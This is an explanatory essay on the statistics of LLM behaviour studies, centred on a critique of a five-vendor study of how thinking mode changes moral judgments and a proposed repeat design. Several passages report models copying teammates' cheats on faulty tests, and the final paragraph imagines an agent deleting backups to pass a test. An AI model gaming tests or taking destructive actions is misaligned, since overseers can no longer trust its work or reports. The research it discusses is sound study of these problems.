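Claims about the effect of thinking have the same limit. Affonso compared three standard models with thinking counterparts. With thinking, cooperation fell by 0.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was 5.6 points higher for DeepSeek R1 than for DeepSeek V3, though these are separate models. The six models played thousands of trials, but they provide only three observations of the effect of thinking in general. The average effect is a 1-point rise, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 11.

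### What can still be claimed about named snapshots

Researchers can still make precise claims about the models they tested. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time (95% interval 63.8% to 79.3%) and GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time (39.8% to 57.0%). Both played against fixed strategies, at temperature 1 and without a system prompt. The difference is well supported for these two snapshots in these games. Someone choosing between the two for similar work doesn't need to know how Anthropic's models differ from OpenAI's in general. Likewise, a study that covers every flagship model on sale this month can describe those models without treating them as a sample from a larger population.

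The snapshots do have to be tested under the same conditions. Affonso had the 16 mostly cheaper models play against each other as well as against fixed strategies, while the nine frontier models played only fixed strategies. This makes the 30-point gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude models hard to interpret, because most of the models respond to how their opponent plays. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent cooperated and in 4.5% after a betrayal. Its opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for Haiku 4.5's opponents. The models' own play caused some of that difference, and the choice of opponents may have caused the rest.

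### Holding one vendor fixed or repeating across vendors

Researchers who want to know what causes a behaviour have good reason to stay with one vendor. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* tested whether models include the security controls expected under SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that handle customer data. Three Claude models each did four programming tasks twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with an added sentence mentioning SOC 2. Adding the sentence raised the share of expected controls in the code by 23 to 50 percentage points. The paper argues that using one vendor rules out differences in training data, training methods and default system prompts as explanations for gaps between models. It acknowledges that its findings on model choice therefore apply only to the Claude family, and proposes repeating the study with other vendors as the first extension.

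With only 24 programs, one per combination of model, task and prompt, the study can't detect small differences between models. But the effect of the sentence is large and appears in all four tasks, so it is convincing for these Claude models. It would be surprising if the sentence had no effect on other vendors' models, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

Vaid's results show that a single-vendor study can miss how differently another vendor's model behaves. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model, never cheated in 84 such runs and reported the faulty test every time. If those runs were independent, the upper end of the Wilson interval for its cheating rate would be 4.4%. Most of Vaid's experiments spread 84 runs over 14 problems. If this one did too, and repeated runs of a problem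 always gave the same result, the 84 runs would count as only 14 observations and the upper end would be 22%.

Even so, the result doesn't show that Anthropic's models in general resist copying cheats. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. Differences in the model snapshots, tasks or harness could explain the reversal.

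Repeating a study with a second vendor can cost less than the original. Gao and Xiao gave six questions about the stock market data to 150 Claude agents, then to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models. Where a question had one obvious meaning, the two groups' typical answers nearly matched. Both found that the gap between buying and selling prices had shrunk by 6.2% a year, and their estimates of the yearly rise in volatility were 3.1% and 2.9%.

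Trading volume rose by about 6% a year if agents measured it in dollars and fell by about 5% a year if they counted shares. Sixty of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of the 35 Codex agents. A study with only Codex agents would have found near-agreement, even though the answer depends on how volume is defined.

Claude models also differed sharply from one another. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet 4.6 agents used one family of statistics, and all of the Opus 4.6 agents used another. Testing a second snapshot from the same vendor would have exposed that difference.

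In their main experiment, Gao and Xiao used Claude models to check whether the conclusions of ten published papers hold up under other reasonable methods of analysis. They then repeated the whole process with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. The fourth arose because GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed a correction that the Claude models had applied throughout. That paper's conclusion survived in 46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's analyses and 10% of Claude's.

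Six out of ten has a 95% Wilson interval of 31% to 83%, so it is a rough estimate of how often the two would agree. The two also agreed on 66% of the 334 individual choices of method that Gao and Xiao compared. But agreement ranged from 45% on one paper to 88% on another, so these choices are not 334 independent observations either.

It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the vendor. Gao and Xiao report one full assessment of each paper by each vendor's models. If the Claude models had assessed the ten papers again, they might have disagreed with their earlier verdicts on one paper or on four. A cross-vendor repeat should therefore also rerun the original model, so that researchers can compare disagreement between vendors with disagreement between two runs of the same model.

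## How a five-vendor study of thinking modes holds up, and what a repeat would need

In May 2026 Madur, an independent researcher, published *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, which compares thinking on and thinking off in one model from each of five vendors. Like the invented study, it uses three runs per configuration, but it has 100 prompts instead of one. Madur is unusually open about the study's weaknesses and released the raw responses, so readers can check how well the evidence supports its conclusions.

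### The experiment and its results

Madur wrote 100 short moral scenarios. Fifteen are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Another 25 concern values such as loyalty and fairness, and ten are current dilemmas on subjects such as autonomous weapons. The other 50 consist of ten cases worded two ways and ten cases written in three versions that differ in a detail about a person, such as nationality or age.

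For each scenario, the model classified an action as permissible or not and selected the ethical framework behind its verdict from a list of six. It usually selected utilitarianism, which judges an action by its consequences, or deontology, which judges it by duties and rights. Madur ran each scenario three times in each mode and compared the majority results. The 3,000 requests cost about $30 and produced 2,963 usable responses.

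| Model | Settings compared | Mean reasoning tokens with thinking | Verdicts changed | Frameworks changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off, budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | none, medium | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal, low | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | off, on | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off, on | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Madur measured agreement among the five models using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it.

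Madur separately analyzed the 21 scenarios on which the models' verdicts differed with thinking off. On these scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs among the five models agreed with thinking off, and 6.7 agreed with it on (p = 0.026). Madur concludes that reasoning "directionally narrows" disagreement on disputed cases.

The study also reports that thinking made three of the models more consistent when a case's personal details were changed, and therefore calls thinking a defensible default where fairness matters. The evidence for this advice is thin, since each model judged ten such cases and the total number of inconsistent results fell from 9 of 50 to 5 of 50. The "three-fold reduction" for DeepSeek is a drop from three inconsistent cases to one.

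### Five different treatments

Madur says repeatedly that the settings do not match across vendors. Claude's 33 reasoning tokens are about a sentence or two. Its budget of 1,024 tokens is the smallest Anthropic accepts, but the model can stop far short of that. Claude's single changed verdict is therefore weak evidence about how longer reasoning would affect its judgments. Gemini also changed only one verdict, after 16 times as much reasoning, which is better evidence that its verdicts are stable.

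DeepSeek and Qwen reasoned the most and also changed the most verdicts. This could easily be a coincidence, because the study compared only five models and they differ in many other ways.

Madur says the study used each vendor's lightest thinking setting, but it ran GPT-5.5 at medium, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists a low setting between none and medium. The finding that 6% of verdicts changed is still valid for medium effort, but it does not measure the effect of OpenAI's lightest setting.

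Gemini's "off" condition may have included some thinking. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, the minimal setting matches no thinking for most queries but does not guarantee that thinking is off. Madur acknowledges this and describes the comparison as minimal versus low thinking. The exceptions Google mentions are complex coding tasks, so the problem is probably small for moral scenarios. The paper gives average token counts only for the thinking condition. Counts for the "off" condition would have helped show whether Gemini was still thinking there.

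Temperatures also differed between models. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen ran at zero, while Claude and GPT-5.5 ran at their vendors' defaults, partly because Anthropic doesn't allow the temperature to be changed when thinking is on. This affects comparisons between models, because verdicts vary more from run to run at a higher temperature. It doesn't bias the comparison between a model's two modes, since both used the same setting. Running Gemini at zero also went against Google's strong recommendation to leave Gemini 3 at 1.0. Google warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance.

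Because of these faults, the table amounts to five separate experiments and can't be used to rank the vendors by how much thinking affects their models. Thinking could still have an effect in Qwen or DeepSeek.

### How many verdicts would have changed anyway

Qwen's verdicts with thinking on and off differed in nine of 99 usable pairs. To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how many would have differed if Madur had run the thinking-off condition twice. A second batch with identical settings, called a *control batch*, would measure this, but the study doesn't have one.

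The three runs within each batch provide a rough substitute. Depending on the configuration, their verdicts differed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. When three runs split 2 to 1, two of the three pairs disagree, so two single runs would disagree on about 0 to 5 scenarios in 100, and majorities of three on somewhat fewer. By this standard, one changed verdict for Claude or Gemini is no evidence of an effect. The 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen are probably more than chance, and GPT-5.5's 6% could be chance or a real effect.

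Chance could explain much more of the change in ethical frameworks. The chosen framework varied within a batch on 4 to 22 scenarios, so two single runs would disagree on roughly 3 to 15 in 100. Thinking changed the framework on 9 to 19. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated framework more often than the verdict. But models had six frameworks to choose from and only two verdicts, and the frameworks varied more even within a batch. A second thinking-off batch would probably also differ from the first more often in framework than in verdict.

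We also can't take the missing control from another study, because models differ so much in how often their outputs change by chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had models judge benchmark answers repeatedly at temperature zero. Between identical runs, Claude Haiku's verdicts changed 0.13% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5's changed 5% to 10% of the time.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found similar differences in a simulated medical agent. They repeated each of 16 invented patient cases ten times. Between pairs of identical runs, the main model changed 8.7% of its decisions overall. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for those about caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for the drug decisions, which may explain some of that variation. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

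In an earlier pilot, the same team changed only a one-line description of the patient and counted how many of 24 decisions changed. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid (US public health insurance for people on low incomes) changed six decisions, and repeating the original description word for word changed five. Without that repeat as a control, the six changes might have looked like evidence of bias.

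That control was also flawed. The team had added some wording to one of the original condition's prompts, so the two supposedly identical conditions differed slightly. Bellibatlu and colleagues disclose this and draw no conclusion about bias from the pilot.

### Why the direction of a change matters

A control batch also has to be read correctly. Suppose a model calls an action permissible with probability p when thinking is off and q when it is on. Two thinking-off runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two thinking runs with probability 2q(1 − q). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that one run from each mode will disagree with probability:

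½ × [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

The rate of disagreement between the modes is the average of the two control rates plus the square of the effect of thinking. If thinking raises the probability from 50% to 60%, the control rates are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the rate of disagreement between the modes is 50%. A real shift of 10 points therefore adds only one point of disagreement, which a study could easily miss.

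Large shifts are much easier to detect. If thinking moves a verdict from almost never permissible to almost always permissible, the squared term is close to 1. Large shifts are also the more likely kind of change in Madur's data, where most verdicts barely varied between runs.

Counting only the number of changes also ignores their direction. If all nine of Qwen's changes had gone the same way, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.004, while a five-to-four split would be no evidence of a shift. The published rates combine both directions, but anyone can count them separately in the released responses.

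One control batch isn't enough, because the control rate is itself an estimate. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a small open model three times on the same 3,380 questions with the same settings, restarting the software each time. Between one pair of runs, 25 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, compared with 62 between another pair. When Rane used the pair with the fewest changes as the control and tested the remaining run against it, an automatic check wrongly reported that the configuration had changed. Rane recommends at least three control runs.

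Two batches are also too few to show whether something went wrong during one of them. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs and found that 221 of 4,116 results (5.4%) changed. It notes that a service problem during one run would look the same as a higher rate of chance changes.

### Disputed scenarios and regression to the mean

The rise in agreement from 5.4 to 6.7 pairs has a more basic problem than a missing control. Madur chose the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them with thinking off. Some of those disagreements came from chance and are unlikely to recur, so agreement on these scenarios should rise in any second batch, with or without thinking. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme first result to be less extreme the second time.

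The 79 remaining scenarios have the opposite problem. The models agreed completely on them with thinking off, so agreement could only stay the same or fall, and it fell on four.

Combining the two groups removes the effect of the selection. Agreement rose on ten of the 21 disputed scenarios and fell on four. Over all 100 scenarios, it rose on ten and fell on eight, a difference that chance would easily produce (p = 0.81, sign test).

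The paper's figures also let us select the scenarios disputed with thinking instead of those disputed without it. An average of 5.4 agreeing pairs is possible only if 15 of the 21 scenarios disputed without thinking had a single dissenting model and the other six split three to two. Together with the other published counts and the p-value, this implies that six of the 21 became unanimous with thinking. The remaining 15 and the four new disputes make 19 scenarios disputed in thinking mode.

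| Scenarios included | Number | Agreeing pairs of 10, thinking off | Agreeing pairs of 10, thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disputed with thinking off | 21 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Disputed with thinking on | 19 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| All | 100 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

The last row is the fair comparison, and both it and the two values of alpha show almost no difference in how much the models disagree with and without thinking. Selecting the scenarios on which the thinking responses disagreed would have made it look as if thinking makes models disagree more.

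The low variation between runs limits how much of the rise a second thinking-off batch could have produced. Suppose each model's verdict varied on three scenarios within its thinking-off batch, and a fresh batch changed about half that many majority verdicts. The five models would then change seven or eight verdicts in total. If the other four models agree on those scenarios, about half of the changes will end a dispute and half will start one. Each dispute that ends adds four agreeing pairs, so the average number of agreeing pairs on the 21 disputed scenarios would rise by about 0.7. If half of the changes fell on scenarios where the other models already disagreed, the rise would be closer to 0.4.

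The observed rise was about 1.2, so under these assumptions chance would account for between a third and somewhat more than half of it. Chance would account for at most a fifth of the rise if each model's verdict varied on only one scenario, and nearly all of it if the verdict varied on five. The released responses show how many scenarios each model's verdict actually varied on.

Even if verdicts very rarely changed by chance, it wouldn't follow that thinking makes models converge. Thinking itself may have changed some verdicts in no consistent direction, which would also raise agreement on scenarios chosen for disagreement and lower it on the rest. That explanation fits the table better than general convergence does.

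Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem and controlled for it in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, a study of debates between AI agents. They gave five copies of GPT-4o the same test questions and selected those on which the copies disagreed. When the copies saw each other's answers, they changed 47% of their own. When asked to reconsider without seeing any other answers, they changed 37%, so most of the changes that seemed to result from the other agents' influence would have happened without it.

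The 37% figure would be too high to apply to Madur's data. Copies of one model disagree only because their answers vary between runs, whereas models from different vendors can disagree consistently. The instruction to reconsider also had its own effect. In a related test, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 17% of its answers when asked to reconsider and 9% when asked only to answer again.

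Madur gives a different reason for caution about the p-value of 0.026. The analysis made about 20 comparisons, and the result isn't significant after correcting for them. Three of the 21 scenarios were also versions of one case, and allowing for this raises the p-value to 0.038. Both points are right, but how the scenarios were selected matters more. The test assumes that if thinking has no effect, agreement is as likely to rise as to fall, which isn't true of scenarios chosen for disagreement.

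Madur notes that thinking created new disputes and warns against concluding that reasoning always improves agreement. Madur also discloses that the scenarios had no outside validation, that models may have memorized the classic ones, and that three runs are too few to support claims about small shifts in framework. Readers can see the selection problem only because Madur published the counts for both groups of scenarios.

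### What fresh prompts and a second date can change

A repeat that reused the same 100 scenarios on one afternoon could confirm Madur's numbers without showing whether they apply to anything else. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, shows how much can depend on the prompt and the date. The paper repeats a 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. They had asked, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich tried this and other wordings, with 100 runs of each. These are the shares of utilitarian answers:

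| Model | Original question | Scenario described in full | "Is it morally permissible?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% |

The difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappears in the last two columns. On the original question, GPT-4o mostly refused or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training triggered by a request for advice.

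Results were more mixed on the footbridge dilemma, in which saving five people means pushing someone to their death. When given a description of the scenario, o3-mini gave utilitarian answers 71% of the time and o3 43%, while the other two models never did. When asked whether pushing was permissible, GPT-4o mini gave utilitarian answers most often, at 92%.

Madur found that wording had very little effect, with models giving the same verdict on both versions of at least nine of the ten reworded pairs. But all the scenarios used the same prompt template, instructions and output format, so these pairs don't test the kind of change that mattered for GPT-4o.

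The date mattered as well. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer to the original question in 30% of 1,000 runs. Nine days later, the same snapshot gave it in 14% of 100 runs. The difference is more than four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Within the first session, the rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the runs, so no problem was visible in that day's data. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or servers, but hadn't recorded the server fingerprint that might have shown one.

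OpenAI had also retired o1-mini by then, and its successor, o3-mini, was a poor substitute. In 1,000 runs of the original footbridge question, o3-mini gave the utilitarian answer 3% of the time, compared with 40% for o1-mini in the first study, mainly because o3-mini refused far more often.

### A design for the repeat

The cheapest first step is to use the released responses to count how many of each model's changes go in each direction, and to compare disagreement within each mode with disagreement between modes. The next step is to rerun the original 100 scenarios on the same models with three thinking-off batches, which would take 4,500 requests and cost about $45 at Madur's average price.

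A repeat has to happen while the study's models are still available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a token budget, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, but users can't switch thinking off on the newest flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI. A repeat with those flagships would have to compare low effort with high effort, so it wouldn't test the effect of turning thinking on.

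A full repeat should use fresh scenarios, written by several people who haven't seen any model's answers to them. For each model, the researchers would run four batches on each of two dates, at least a week apart:

| Batch | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Thinking off, first | Baseline, and the basis for choosing disputed scenarios |
| Thinking off, second | Control for chance changes |
| Low effort | Effect of a little reasoning |
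| High effort | Whether more reasoning has a larger or different effect |

This gives each model four thinking-off batches, which meets Rane's minimum of three and shows whether verdicts change more between dates than within a single date. On each date, the researchers would mix the requests from all four batches in random order, as Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend.

Every model would run at its default temperature. The researchers would log reasoning tokens and the other details of each run in all four batches, and check that the token amounts differ before looking at any verdicts. If Claude still averages 33 tokens with a much larger budget, the study has no high-effort condition for it. DeepSeek and Qwen had only an on-off switch for thinking on the host Madur used, so they would need a second thinking batch in place of the two effort levels.

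The preregistered main test could compare, for each model separately, whether thinking changes more majority verdicts than the second thinking-off batch does. If the true rates of change are 8% and 3%, the sample-size formula, with a correction for testing five models, gives about 480 scenarios, so 500 would be a reasonable target. The same plan would name the direction of the changes as a secondary test.

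To study disputed scenarios fairly, the researchers would use the first thinking-off batch to choose them, then compare the second thinking-off batch with the thinking batches. Regression to the mean affects all of the later batches equally, so the selection can't explain a difference between them. If a fifth of the 500 scenarios are disputed and the results vary as much as Madur's, this comparison could detect a true gain of about 0.7 agreeing pairs.

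With three runs per scenario, the whole design takes 60,000 requests. If high-effort requests cost ten times Madur's average and the others cost the same as before, the total would be about $2,000. Writing 500 good scenarios would probably cost more and take longer than running them.

### Why ten repeats cannot detect a five-point shift

Even this design would be slightly too small for one of Madur's suggestive results. With thinking on, DeepSeek's share of utilitarian labels rose from 43% to 48%. If the two sets of responses were independent, detecting a true shift of this size with 80% power would take:

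(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.43 × 0.57 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.05² ≈ 1,550 observations per mode

Madur recommends at least ten runs per scenario for claims about such shifts. Ten runs of 100 scenarios give 1,000 observations per mode, but these are far from independent. Since the framework varied within a batch on at most 22 of the 100 scenarios, the correlation between runs of the same scenario must be about 0.7 or higher. At 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so the 1,000 runs provide as much information as 137 independent ones. More runs of the same 100 scenarios could not raise that number above 143.

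Comparing the modes scenario by scenario helps much more. Thinking changed DeepSeek's framework on 19% of scenarios. If all of those changes involved the utilitarian label, a paired comparison would need about 590 scenarios, using the majority label from three runs in each mode. With 100 scenarios, it could reliably detect a shift of about 12 points or more, and with 500, a shift of just over 5.

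### Wording that fits the evidence

Much of the trouble with small studies comes from a single sentence in the abstract that claims more than the data support. A fixed scale of wording would help authors avoid this and show readers what a study has checked. This scale's thresholds are judgments, and reasonable people would set them somewhat higher or lower.

| Wording | Minimum evidence |
| --- | --- |
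| "We saw this once" | One run with a complete log and a transcript that a person has read, or one batch with its counts |
| "It recurs in this configuration" | At least 20 fresh runs, planned after the first sighting and reported with an interval. For a difference, 20 runs on each side and an interval that excludes zero |
| "It holds over prompts and dates" | At least 50 new, independently written prompts, two dates at least a week apart, control batches, a preregistered test and the same direction on both dates |
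| "It holds over settings" | The same result at two or more effort levels whose token counts differ at least twofold, and with two system prompts or harnesses |
| "It holds across vendors" | The same direction in at least six models from six developers, with control batches for each |

Some of the numbers follow from the statistics. Twenty runs on each side are just about enough to tell a rate of 30% from one of 70%, and 50 prompts are enough to detect a difference of about 20 points. The sign test can reach significance with as few as six models if they all change in the same direction. With nine models, the result can still be significant if one doesn't follow the others. The one-week gap is more arbitrary, because a vendor may change nothing for months or make a change the next morning.

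The last two grades are separate checks, so a study may pass one without the other. Researchers could then report, for example, that a result "holds across six vendors at default settings". The scale doesn't include claims that one vendor's models differ from everyone else's, because those require several snapshots from each vendor.

On this scale, Madur's changed verdicts are "seen once". They come from many prompts, but from a single date and without a control batch. GPT-4o's reluctance to endorse pulling the lever "recurs in this configuration", because Pfeffer and colleagues found it and Himmelreich found it again on two dates, each time with the original question. It doesn't hold over prompts. The invented study's finding that thinking models refuse more often is also "seen once", and testing ten vendors on the same day would not have changed that.

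### Would such standards stop exploratory work?

One objection is that few people could afford to meet these standards. An independent researcher with $30 can run Madur's study but not the repeat, and agent tasks are far more expensive. At $10 per run, running 50 tasks in two thinking-off batches and one thinking batch, on each of two dates, would cost $3,000 for one model. If journals and readers ignored everything below the third grade, most of the evidence would come from vendors and well-funded institutes, which may have less interest in finding faults.

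That would be a bad outcome, but the scale restricts only what authors claim, so they can still publish small studies. The first grade requires only an accurate record. Pfeffer and colleagues presented their work as a call for a larger research programme, and Himmelreich responded with 100 runs per wording. If a small study releases its prompts, settings and responses, someone else can also add the second date or the sixth vendor, so no single team has to do the work for every grade.

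The objection is stronger when a model is withdrawn before anyone can test it twice. Even a careful study of a preview model that was available for three weeks may never be graded above "seen once". It's still worth publishing, but the lower grade is accurate because nobody knows whether the result would have recurred.

Urgent safety findings shouldn't wait for a higher grade either. If an agent deletes a company's backups in order to pass a test, one verified transcript is reason enough to warn the vendor and restrict the agent's access that day.
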